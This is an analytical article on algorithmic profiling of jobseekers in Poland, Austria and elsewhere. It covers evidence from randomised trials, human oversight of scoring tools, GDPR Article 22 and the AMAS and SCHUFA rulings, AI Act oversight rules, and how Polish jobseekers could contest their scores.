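### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A rule requiring people to oversee a tool may give false reassurance if they often fail to correct it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such rules can do harm by making bad tools easier to adopt. It examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as does Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some policies are stricter. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when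 federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

Green points out that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they can't do it reliably. If he is right, a law that allows an algorithm because a person will oversee it relies on a safeguard that doesn't work. Officials can then adopt a tool without dealing with its basic faults. When it harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who failed to step in.

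The Polish case supports much of this. The ministry used the low override rate to defend a formula it hadn't tested. But if Green's explanation rests mainly on people trusting algorithms too much, it fits less well, because Polish caseworkers distrusted the tool and still didn't override it. Training them to be more sceptical would have done little about the written justification or the five-minute interview.

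Green would let governments use algorithms, but not hand decisions over to them entirely. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency could use the tool only after approval. A tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would be rejected even if a person had the final say. Poland's formula was secret and untested, so it would have had trouble passing the first stage.

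### When discretion can work

The Polish research suggests a reply to Green. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that the reluctance to override the tool depends on context, so if oversight fails in badly run offices, that doesn't prove it must fail everywhere. Some of the studies reviewed by Sirman-Winkler and colleagues also suggest this. In Germany, Dolata and colleagues found that information from the computer system helped employment advisers have more personal conversations with jobseekers, and influenced those conversations only as far as the adviser allowed.

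This is evidence that staff can keep their independence, but it doesn't show that their decisions are better than the tool's. The Swiss and Swedish comparisons give no reason to think that caseworkers are generally better at forecasting unemployment. The case for discretion is stronger when the caseworker knows something important that the tool doesn't include. Austria's AMAS left out housing, for example, and the Polish questionnaire had no option for a criminal record. A caseworker who learns that someone is about to lose their home has a good reason to depart from the score.

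For that to happen, the interview has to be long enough for the subject to come up. The caseworker has to know what each group is for and have the authority to change the result with no more trouble than accepting it. This costs money. With 234 jobseekers per caseworker, an extra 15 minutes each would take about 58 hours, or roughly a week and a half of full-time work. An agency that adopted profiling to save staff time may not want to pay for this, but without it the caseworker's final say is worth much less.

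Green's proposal allows this kind of discretion if the agency can show that it works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* asks for continuous and rigorous assessment of how effective human control is, and warns that oversight without it could leave people worse off. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a checklist for judging whether human intervention can work, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*. An agency can use a checklist to check that its caseworkers have enough time and authority, but it will have to test them on cases with known mistakes to find out whether they catch any.

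## Does profiling help people find work?

Catching a profiling tool's mistakes helps jobseekers only if the service they then receive is useful, and accuracy figures can't show whether it is. Suppose an agency predicts that 60 of 100 flagged people will become long-term unemployed, and sends all 100 on a course. If 60 do, the forecast was right, but the course may have had no effect. If only 40 do, the forecast looks less accurate, possibly because the course kept 20 people out of long-term unemployment.

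*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that agencies should judge predictive tools by their effect on decisions and outcomes. Its examples from education show mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for spotting likely school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect.

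### What a trial has to compare

Flagged jobseekers had worse prospects to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would make almost any service look harmful. Random assignment avoids this problem. If an agency draws lots to decide which flagged people get a course, then apart from the course itself, those who get it and those who don't should differ only by chance.

Such a trial tests only the course. To test the score, the agency would have to compare people it chose by score with people it chose some other way, such as at random.

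Where an agency already uses a cut-off, researchers can compare people just above and just below it without needing a lottery, a method called regression discontinuity. In Flanders, they would compare jobseekers just either side of the 35% line. Black, Galdo and Smith (2007), in *Evaluating the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services System*, applied this method to the American programme. The method measures the effect only for people near the line, and it fails if staff can move people across. Polish caseworkers who adjusted answers to keep someone out of the third profile would have made such a comparison unreliable.

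### Kentucky's lottery

Kentucky scored claimants on a 20-point scale according to the share of their benefit entitlement that a model expected them to use. A score of 20 meant 95% to 100%, and 19 meant 90% to 95%. The state called in the highest scorers first and continued down the scale until the places ran out.

Local offices sometimes had too few places left for everyone with the same score. If ten people scored 16 and seven places were left, the state drew lots to choose the seven. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used these draws as an experiment. The 286 draws between October 1994 and June 1996 sent 1,236 people to compulsory services and exempted 745.

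Those called in received benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks and earned about $1,054 more over the following year. They also received $143 less in benefits, but at the average payment of $168 a week, 2.2 fewer weeks should have saved about $370, and $143 corresponds to only 0.85 weeks. Black and colleagues traced part of the gap to people who returned to benefits, whose records sometimes included the new payments but not the new weeks. The 2.2-week figure is therefore probably too high. The $143 saving was still larger than the scheme's cost to the benefit system, which was about $12 per person called in, or $22 with start-up costs, not counting longer training by outside providers.

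Much of the effect came before any services began. A letter told people they had to attend or lose their benefits, and it usually arrived in the third or fourth week of the claim. About 13% of those called in stopped claiming after two weeks of benefits, compared with about 4% of the control group. That difference was three quarters of the largest gap between the two groups at any point.

The services were modest. Most people who attended the orientation were referred to job-search activities lasting four to six hours, and only 14% to education or training. For someone who could find work without help, the requirement mainly made staying on benefits more burdensome.

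People called in left benefits sooner, but they were also 6 percentage points more likely to return after a break, which suggests that some took jobs that didn't last. Their extra earnings came almost entirely in the first six months. Over the following year, their earnings did not differ significantly from the control group's.

Black and colleagues also showed how misleading the results would have been without the lottery. They compared all claimants who were called in with all who weren't, adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and experience. They estimated an earnings gain of $350, or $82 when they also adjusted for the score. In one version, the programme appeared to increase benefit payments by $240.

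### Did the score find the right people?

Kentucky's model predicted moderately well. The people it selected used 78% of their entitlement on average, compared with 67% for a random selection and about 93% for a perfect one. But the effect of being called in didn't rise steadily with the score, so the results didn't support the idea that the people at highest risk gain most. The test was limited, because the groups were small and the draws included nobody who scored 20.

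The Kentucky programme seemed to have its largest effect on people who would otherwise have claimed for a middling length of time. It did little for those who would otherwise have used up their benefits. AMS made a similar argument in Austria for concentrating money on the middle group. However, the Kentucky pattern is based on how long people would have claimed without the programme, which no agency knows in advance. It also assumes that the programme left people's order from shortest to longest claim unchanged. The programme was also much less intensive than the expensive courses AMS had in mind.

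A newer American trial suggests that calling claimants in can help even when no score is used to select them. Rhode Island chose about 150 new claimants a week at random, later 135, and required them to meet a job coach, usually online. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) covers 23,549 people who claimed between February 2022 and September 2023. Being selected shortened claimants' time on benefits by two weeks, from an average of 17.3, and raised their annual wages by $1,153. The share back in work rose by 1.5 percentage points. The state saved $2.64 in benefits for every dollar it spent.

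The reduction in benefits was much larger than the gain in employment. Better-educated and higher-earning claimants, for example, spent nearly two fewer weeks on benefits but were only slightly more likely to be in work. (The wage records leave out self-employment and jobs in other states, which matters because 16% of the state's workers commute across the border.) An agency that counts only weeks of benefit saved would therefore overstate how much it helps people find jobs.

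In an exploratory analysis of the Rhode Island data, older workers and those on lower incomes gained the most in wages. In Kentucky, the effect clearly differed only by age, and was again larger for older people. In AMAS, being over fifty led to one of the biggest deductions from a jobseeker's score. The American results are a reason to doubt that people with poor predicted chances gain little from help, at least when the help is a short meeting with a job coach.

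Sweden's employment service used a statistical tool with about 30 variables to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, according to IFAU (2024), the Swedish institute for evaluating labour market policy. Those with medium chances could go to private providers under a scheme called Rusta och matcha, roughly "equip and match". IFAU's *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (2024) compares people whom a lottery assigned to the scheme with people it did not. The scheme cost more than the alternatives and had no substantial effect on earnings or lasting employment. Participants for whom providers received higher payments did no better than the others.

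The business federation Svenskt Näringsliv objects that many of those assigned never took part, so the comparison understates what the scheme did for participants. When it estimated the effect of taking part, 24 of 30 results were positive, but only some were clearly above zero. The objection has some merit, since wide margins of error can hide a real benefit. But the federation's method assumes that assignment has no effect on people who don't take part. Li and colleagues rejected that assumption for Rhode Island, where a letter alone could prompt someone to leave benefits. An agency deciding whether to buy a scheme also needs to consider its effect across everyone assigned, including those who won't take part.

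None of these trials compared selection by score with another way of choosing people. A pilot in Michigan came closer by comparing targeted and random referrals of welfare recipients. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report that targeting improved employment cost-effectively.

### The Swiss experiment

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner ran a more ambitious trial in Switzerland in 2005. Their system used the records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers to estimate how each jobseeker would fare in each type of programme. It then ranked programmes by expected benefit rather than people by risk.

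Caseworkers could see how many months each person was expected to spend in stable work over the next year under each of six to eight options. In one example, the prediction was 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 after a computer course and 2.7 after a course in job search. The system marked the options that were statistically the best and updated the figures every two weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to see the predictions and 137 to a control group without access. They randomised caseworkers instead of jobseekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might use what they learned with the rest. Caseworkers in both groups could still choose any programme. The system also calculated predictions for the control group's clients but hid them, so the researchers could see how often caseworkers would have matched the recommendations by coincidence.

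| Programme chosen within 90 days | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Matched any option marked as best | 29% | 29% |

Access to the predictions did not change caseworkers' choices. They looked at the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. These figures mostly leave out Geneva, where staff ignored the system almost completely. Unsurprisingly, the researchers found no clear effect on employment.

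Hardly anyone acted on the recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were good. It does show that offering caseworkers better information may change nothing. Polish caseworkers accepted almost every result from a tool they distrusted, while Swiss caseworkers disregarded theirs. One difference is that rejecting the result took extra work in Poland, while looking at it took extra work in Switzerland.

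Some caseworkers may also have had goals other than getting their clients back to work quickly. In a survey, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the jobseeker's personal situation, and only 25% chose a rapid return to work, which Swiss law emphasises. A forecast of months in employment is of little use to a caseworker who sends someone on a course to restore their confidence.

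Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the predictions during a pilot. That would let an agency test the recommendations, but the agency would still have to find out whether staff used them once the bonus stopped.

### Simulated gains and measured gains

Much of the evidence for matching people to programmes comes from simulations. Researchers use old records to estimate how different kinds of people fared in each programme, then simulate reassigning everyone and calculate how many more would have found work. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) summarises several such studies. In Belgium, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens found that a short decision tree would have produced better outcomes than either the caseworkers' choices or random assignment. Swiss studies also support using simple trees. Behncke and colleagues cite earlier Swiss work in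 which caseworkers did no better than chance.

These results are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the jobseeker's prospects. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients on computer courses and nobody recorded motivation, the courses will look more effective than they are. A simulation also assumes that staff follow the recommendations, but the Swiss caseworkers did not.

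The best field evidence so far comes from a related problem, deciding where to settle refugees. Switzerland assigns them to its 26 cantons, or regions, and an algorithm called GeoMatch predicts how much each person would work in each canton. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, tested it on 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family, between January 2020 and June 2023. Half received the algorithm's recommendation and half a random canton, under identical quotas. Because of the quotas, the algorithm could improve its results only by matching people to cantons better, not by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs.

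Refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 4.3 points. At the three-year mark, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of control cases, and the algorithm raised that share by 5.2 points.

Placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations. They didn't know which ones came from the algorithm, and they normally place refugees from records without meeting them, so they probably had less reason than a caseworker who knows the client to prefer their own choice.

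The gain was indistinguishable from zero for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The model had predicted an improvement in both periods, so an agency relying on its forecast would have been wrong about the first two years. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic made the model's training data a poor guide to the labour market, though they hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

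The researchers who developed the method also ran the trial, but they published their main measure before they received the employment data, and the outcomes came from official registers. The trial shows that assigning people by predicted outcome can work outside a simulation. Whether it would work for training courses is less certain, because a canton shapes a refugee's opportunities for years, while a computer course may last only a few weeks.

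### Tools without an evaluation

Two early systems that recommended services to individuals ended before anyone measured their effect on employment. Canada developed one between 1994 and 1999 but never used it with jobseekers, partly because of concerns about data security and partly because caseworkers feared losing their jobs. The US state of Georgia tried another in two career centres and soon dropped it.

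Evidence is also lacking beyond these two cases. In 2021, van Landeghem and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet appear to have carefully evaluated whether complex statistical profiling improves jobseekers' outcomes. AMAS never operated nationwide, so nobody could observe how AMS's spending plan would have affected employment. In Poland, Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues studied how the ministry built its points system and how caseworkers used it, so their research can't show whether the people in each profile found work sooner.

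Kentucky's method would suit many agencies that ration places by score. Its random draws involved about 3% of claimants, and nobody lost a place to someone with a lower score.

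## When does the law accept that a human made the decision?

Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles their software proposed, but formally a person made every decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, strictly limits important decisions that a computer makes alone, and is less strict about decisions that a person makes with a computer's help. An agency therefore has a reason to say that its caseworkers decide, and a court may have to determine whether they do.

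### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule explicitly includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. That definition covers points systems like Poland's as well as regression models. The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

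The article makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law allows while protecting the person's rights. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, said only the last exception was relevant to AMS. Such a law must at least let people ask for a human to step in, put their own case and contest the decision. It must also require suitable statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including the health data that AMAS used.

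Human involvement before a decision can take the case outside Article 22, which otherwise lets the person demand human review of an automated decision, among other protections. An agency that has a caseworker confirm every score may therefore avoid the duty to offer that review. If the caseworker's confirmation is a formality, the jobseeker has less protection than if the agency had admitted that the computer decided.

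In their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines did not settle how a court should treat a competent official who is free to depart from a score but almost never does.

### The SCHUFA ruling

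The Court of Justice addressed that problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the result to banks, which decide whether to lend. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether Article 22 could apply to this calculation, according to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*.

The Court of Justice divided Article 22 into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's score met each of them:

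1. There must be a decision. The court gave this word a broad meaning, which can include the result of a calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced its score automatically.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

A score is therefore itself an automated decision if someone else's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends on it decisively. The authentic German text uses the word *maßgeblich* for "decisively". The official English translation uses "draws strongly", which sounds like a slightly lower standard.

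The ruling changes what an organisation gains by adding a human. If the bank's refusal counts as the decision, a loan officer's review of the file might be enough to make it not "solely" automated. If the score already counts as the decision, the officer reviews the file too late to change how the score was produced, and the officer's role matters only as evidence of how much the score influenced the outcome.

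The court chose this reading to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could call its score mere preparation and Article 22 would not apply to it. The consumer would also have trouble getting an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

That argument is weaker for an employment service that both calculates the score and decides who gets help, because a jobseeker can put all their questions to the same agency. But the other part of the court's reasoning still applies, since a caseworker can follow a score as closely as a bank does.

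### The ban on AMAS and the first appeal

The dispute over AMAS produced four rulings in five years:

| Date | Who ruled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then |
| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban |
| 21 December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Annulled the court ruling of 2020 and sent the case back |
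| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban again |

The data protection authority objected mainly that no law specifically allowed the profiling. The statute governing AMS set out the agency's tasks in general terms. In the authority's view, combining a jobseeker's data into a score created new information about that person, an "informational added value" that the law had to mention explicitly.

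The authority also considered AMAS to be automated decision-making under Article 22. It accepted that AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but gave this little weight because it thought the guidelines did not bind AMS and nobody could review whether staff followed them. It also could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the score alone. During the appeal it added that AMS had shortened consultations, so advisers might adopt the score routinely.

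The Federal Administrative Court disagreed on nearly everything. It saw no added value in the score, because an adviser who assesses someone's chances without a computer has to weigh the same facts. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. It also held that the guidelines did bind everyone at AMS. The guidelines required advisers to discuss the calculated chances with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then make the decision themselves.

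On the shortened consultations, the court distinguished between whether a system is lawful and whether the agency ensures that staff use it lawfully, and said that only the first question was before it. It also noted that the authority itself had accepted that AMS's internal safeguards were adequate.

This distinction let the court decide the case from documents. It also excluded the facts that would best show what advisers did. A guideline can require an adviser to form an independent view, but the length of the appointment strongly affects whether the adviser can.

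### Why the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it. It rejected the authority's main objection, that AMS lacked a legal basis. It held that advising jobseekers and agreeing a support plan with them is not an exercise of official power under Austrian law, so a stricter national rule for public authorities did not apply. The GDPR requires the law to describe the public task clearly, but not to name every way of processing data for it. The court found the AMS statute clear enough, and considered getting people into work important enough to justify using health data.

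Article 22 was a separate question, and here the court rejected the reasoning that had cleared AMAS in 2020. Its argument, in paragraphs 79 to 81 of the judgment, has four steps:

1. The calculated score is itself an automated decision if it decisively determines a jobseeker's group and so has a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. The adviser's final say does not prevent this, because the bank had the final say in SCHUFA too.
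3. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS *exclusively*. AMAS could still have been *decisive*.
4. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much weight they gave them, or how they were meant to use the score. Nobody could therefore judge how decisive it was.

The court annulled the lower court's 2020 ruling and told that court to hold a hearing where both sides could present more facts. It did not find AMAS unlawful. The stated ground for annulment, "unlawfulness of its content", refers to the lower court's ruling and not to AMAS.

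Some commentaries misreported the ruling. IOE's *Austria*, a news item from an international employers' organisation, wrongly said the court had "confirmed" that AMS's use of the algorithm qualified as automated decision-making. Its headline also described the case as being about hiring, although AMAS sorted jobseekers for support and played no part in employers' hiring decisions.

The missing facts could have decided the case. If AMAS fell under Article 22, it was prohibited unless an exception applied, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof could see no provision in the AMS statute that would qualify. The court left a small chance of an exception, because a legal basis doesn't have to be an act of parliament and the lower court had not checked whether some other sufficiently clear rule existed. But AMS's safest defence was to show that advisers, not the score, determined the groups.

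### Would the wrong group have been serious enough?

Even a decisive score falls outside Article 22 if its effects are minor. The Dutch Work Profiler's score may well be decisive, but at worst it delays a personal interview by six months, so a court could reasonably find that the effect is not significant enough.

AMAS is harder to judge. When discussing national law, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof pointed out that jobseekers have no legal claim to a particular support plan, and that AMS can't cut someone's benefit directly because of the plan. These points weaken the case that the group had a *legal* effect. But Article 22 also covers effects that are similarly significant in practice, and neither point shows that the effect was small.

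According to PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training. That percentage counts types of support without considering how much each would help a particular person. Someone who needs to retrain after an injury may lose the one measure that would have helped and gain little from the others.

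### What the court relied on in 2025

When the case came back, the Federal Administrative Court found that advisers made the decision. Their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", in the translation that PPC Land gives. The court relied on a set of safeguards:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their chances.
- AMS trained advisers to make their own assessment and to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, debt, housing and detailed qualifications.
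- Advisers could correct the result, and had to do so when their own assessment differed.
- The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction later.
- Advisers could read a computer-generated explanation of why the model had put someone in a group.
- Each regional office had an "AMAS representative" who could check a result that an adviser doubted.
- Offices monitored how often advisers changed results, so that managers could step in if someone accepted them routinely.
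- Advisers had to explain their assessment and record any disagreement with the jobseeker.
- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The list is better than what Polish caseworkers had. Their formula was secret, and logging discouraged them from overriding its results. AMS planned to use similar records to find advisers who agreed with the system too often. Monitoring can therefore encourage or discourage independent judgement, depending on whether managers question agreement or overrides.

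Counting corrections can also miss an adviser who routinely defers to the system. An adviser who knows that managers look for people with no corrections can make a few harmless ones each month and accept everything else. Checking individual cases might reveal this.

The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their discretion. The court found that AMS had done enough to prevent and correct this, and saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite clear instructions not to.

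### Evidence about a tool that never became compulsory

The evidence is the weak point in that answer. AMS had written guidelines, trained staff and designed checks, but advisers never had to use AMAS nationwide. A trial had been running since late 2018 and could have provided figures on how often advisers disagreed with the score, how often they corrected it and how long they spent with each person. PPC Land, VOL.AT and Eurofound, an EU agency for research on work, mention no such figures in their accounts of the 2025 ruling.

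In 2023 the case was sent back because nobody had established how much weight advisers gave to the score and to other factors. The safeguards are relevant evidence of how much weight AMS wanted advisers to give the score, especially the rule that they had to correct results they disagreed with. But Polish caseworkers were also allowed to change a profile, and a court that looked only at the Polish rules would have learnt little about what caseworkers did.

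AMS can fairly reply that it had no records of compulsory use because the authority banned the tool before compulsory use began. If a court had demanded such records, no agency could defend a new system against a ban imposed before its launch. A system banned that early has to be judged on the plan for its use, and AMS's plan was serious.

A compromise would have been to allow a limited launch on condition that AMS measured how advisers used the score and reported the results by a fixed date. The 2025 court was in a poor position to order this. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, told VOL.AT that the ban had forced the agency to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing most of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. All three court rulings came after that, so they concerned a system that AMS no longer had.

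For the same reason, Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) is misleading when it says that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use". The ruling supports similar tools at most, and only if they have similar safeguards.

According to the same database entry, the court allowed no ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one. VOL.AT called the annulment final. The authority's newsletter from late 2025 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) does not mention an AMAS appeal, but it covers only a selection of recent court cases, so this is only weak evidence that there was none.

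### How could a court tell whether a score is decisive?

An override rate can't settle the question, because advisers who agree with a score may have reached the same conclusion without it.

An agency could measure the score's influence by showing advisers the same test cases with different scores. Suppose it prepares 100 case files and presents each one to two groups of similar advisers (the figures are invented). In one version the tool proposes the middle group, and in the other it proposes the low group:

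| Tool's proposal | Advisers choose middle | Advisers choose low |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 90 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 80 |

The jobseekers are identical in both rows, so the score alone moved 70 of the 100 cases from one group to the other. A court could hardly call such a score advisory. If the middle column had shown 55 and 50, the score would have moved only about five cases, and the advisers could much more plausibly claim to have made the decisions.

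The law does not specify where between five and seventy "decisive" begins. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled on an extreme case, in which a poor score nearly always led to refusal. In less extreme cases, national courts have to decide for themselves, and two courts could reach different conclusions on the same evidence.

Training records alone can't answer the question, because advisers in both rows may have attended the same course and signed the same guidelines. Advisers who know they are being studied may also take more care with test files than they usually would, so an agency could combine the test with records from real consultations.

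Austria's courts have since insisted on concrete facts in a case where this helped a credit agency rather than the person it had scored. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on a man who wanted the agency to explain its automated scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. The lower court found that a bad score could lead such a company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, and it considered that possibility sufficient.

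The Verwaltungsgerichtshof cited its AMAS judgment and held that the right to this information depends on a concrete automated decision with a significant effect on the person. The lower court had not identified any decision about the man, so it could not say whether the score had shaped one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for the same kind of reason as it had sent back the AMAS case in 2023.

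The requirement is consistent, but organisations can meet it more easily than individuals can. A jobseeker knows which course they didn't get, but the agency holds the score, the adviser's notes and the record of any correction, which a court would need to link the score to the lost course. In the AMAS case, a regulator could at least demand documents from AMS on everyone's behalf.

### Oversight under the AI Act

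Under Article 22, most of the protections depend on whether a court finds that a human or a computer made the decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates certain "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision, and human oversight is one of its requirements for them.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name jobseeker profiling. The closest entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A tool that controls access to job programmes could fit this entry, although an agency might argue that a training course is not an "essential" service. The recruitment entry covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, which is closer to matching people with vacancies than to profiling.

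The Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for an assessment that a person makes. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. An agency whose profiling tool is on the list therefore could not avoid these rules by arguing that the adviser has the final say, although that argument succeeded for AMS under Article 22.

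A points system might escape them for another reason. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Poland's questionnaire would probably fall outside it, even though its design was less accurate and its effects were more severe than those of many statistical tools. The case for covering a regression such as AMAS is stronger because it learns its weights from data, but it is simple enough that an agency could dispute this. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because its definition of profiling doesn't depend on the technique.

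Article 14 sets out what oversight of a high-risk system requires. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Several of AMS's safeguards, such as the explanations and the power to correct results, would have been a good start.

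These duties would have addressed some of Poland's problems. Caseworkers there could override the result but knew too little about the scoring to interpret it. However, Article 14 mostly concerns what people are *able* to do, and a caseworker who is able to override a score may still have only five minutes for the interview. An agency that takes the word "support" seriously would have to provide enough time, though the article sets no minimum time and no rate at which overseers must catch mistakes. Green's objection to relying on human oversight therefore applies here too.

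The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a consultation in March 2025 on guidance about meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. The guidance makes the organisation responsible for the software's design and for giving the person who intervenes the knowledge, time and authority to do so. This is more practical than asking whether a human was present, and an employment service could use it before a dispute begins. But it is only guidance, and a court could interpret the GDPR differently.

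### Dates and proposed changes

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest for the uses described here. An agency planning a new tool can therefore no longer rely on the 2026 date.

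The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on the same day, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would reword Article 22, turning the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision into a list of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Banks and online lenders have more to gain from this than employment services, which need a law that permits such decisions.

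The Datenschutzbehörde considers the package much more than a technical update and expects the EU's Parliament and Council to negotiate over it for at least two or three years. The proposed rewording still refers to "solely" automated decisions, so courts would still have to decide, as they did with AMAS, when a person who follows a score has made their own decision.

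## Can jobseekers learn how they were scored and contest it?

A jobseeker who suspects that a score is wrong has much less power to investigate than a court, which can order the agency to produce its guidelines and records on how it uses the score. Contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, takes four steps. The jobseeker has to know that a tool scored them, see the data and logic behind the result, find someone who must consider a complaint, and get the result changed if it is wrong.

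The invented Polish jobseeker with 62 points fell into the third profile, which excluded her from the regular job programmes. A different answer about minimum-wage work would have moved her out of that profile. To argue for that change, she would have had to know which answer the caseworker had picked, that it added seven points instead of one, and that the third profile started above 59.

### What Polish jobseekers knew

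Jobseekers in Poland could learn their profile, and offices had to tell them what help it included. The labour ministry's handbook advised caseworkers to mention an electronic questionnaire before the interview and discuss "the result" afterwards. But the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) noted that the handbook's suggested introduction did not cover jobseekers' rights. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), jobseekers didn't know what data the tool used, which answers staff had chosen for them or how the software calculated the score.

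They also couldn't refuse profiling without losing their unemployed status, and with it the free health insurance that had led some of them to register. They could register as a "person looking for work" without a profile, but that status came with no unemployment benefit, no health insurance and less help.

### How the scoring rules became public

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked the ministry for the questionnaire in June 2014, soon after profiling began. The ministry sent the questions and asked the foundation not to circulate them, but the foundation put them on its website. A news site also published the staff handbook, which listed the possible answers but not the points for each one.

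In July 2015 the foundation asked for the points attached to each answer and the boundaries between profiles. The ministry replied that these were not public information, so the foundation sued. The Warsaw administrative court's judgment, *II SAB/Wa 1012/15* (2016), sets out both sides' arguments.

The foundation argued that the points determined how public offices handled people's cases, and that the consequences could be severe. Of the 104 randomly chosen offices it had data from, 40 had launched neither of the two main kinds of scheme open to the third profile, so people in that profile might get no help there.

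The ministry compared the blank questionnaire to an unused exam paper or psychological test, which earlier court rulings had treated as too abstract to count as public information. It also argued that publication would harm the public, because the few people who saw the scoring rules could prepare for the interview and manipulate their answers.

The court ruled for the foundation on 5 April 2016. It reasoned that although the caseworker might exercise judgement over the final profile, the ministry had fixed the points in advance, and these were public information. It ordered the minister to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment.

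The court did not quite order publication. It said that if the ministry feared manipulation, it should have issued a formal refusal based on a secret protected by law. The court did not have to decide whether that fear would justify a refusal. According to HIIG, the scoring rules became public after the judgment. By then, offices had been profiling people for about two years.

### Was the ministry right about gaming?

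The ministry's fear was reasonable for part of the questionnaire. Five answers about attitude gave the invented jobseeker 30 of her 62 points, and someone who knew the scoring could have avoided all 30 by claiming to be eager for any job. Nobody could do the same with age or education, which the software took from the register. The ministry could have published the points for those facts and argued only about whether to publish the rest.

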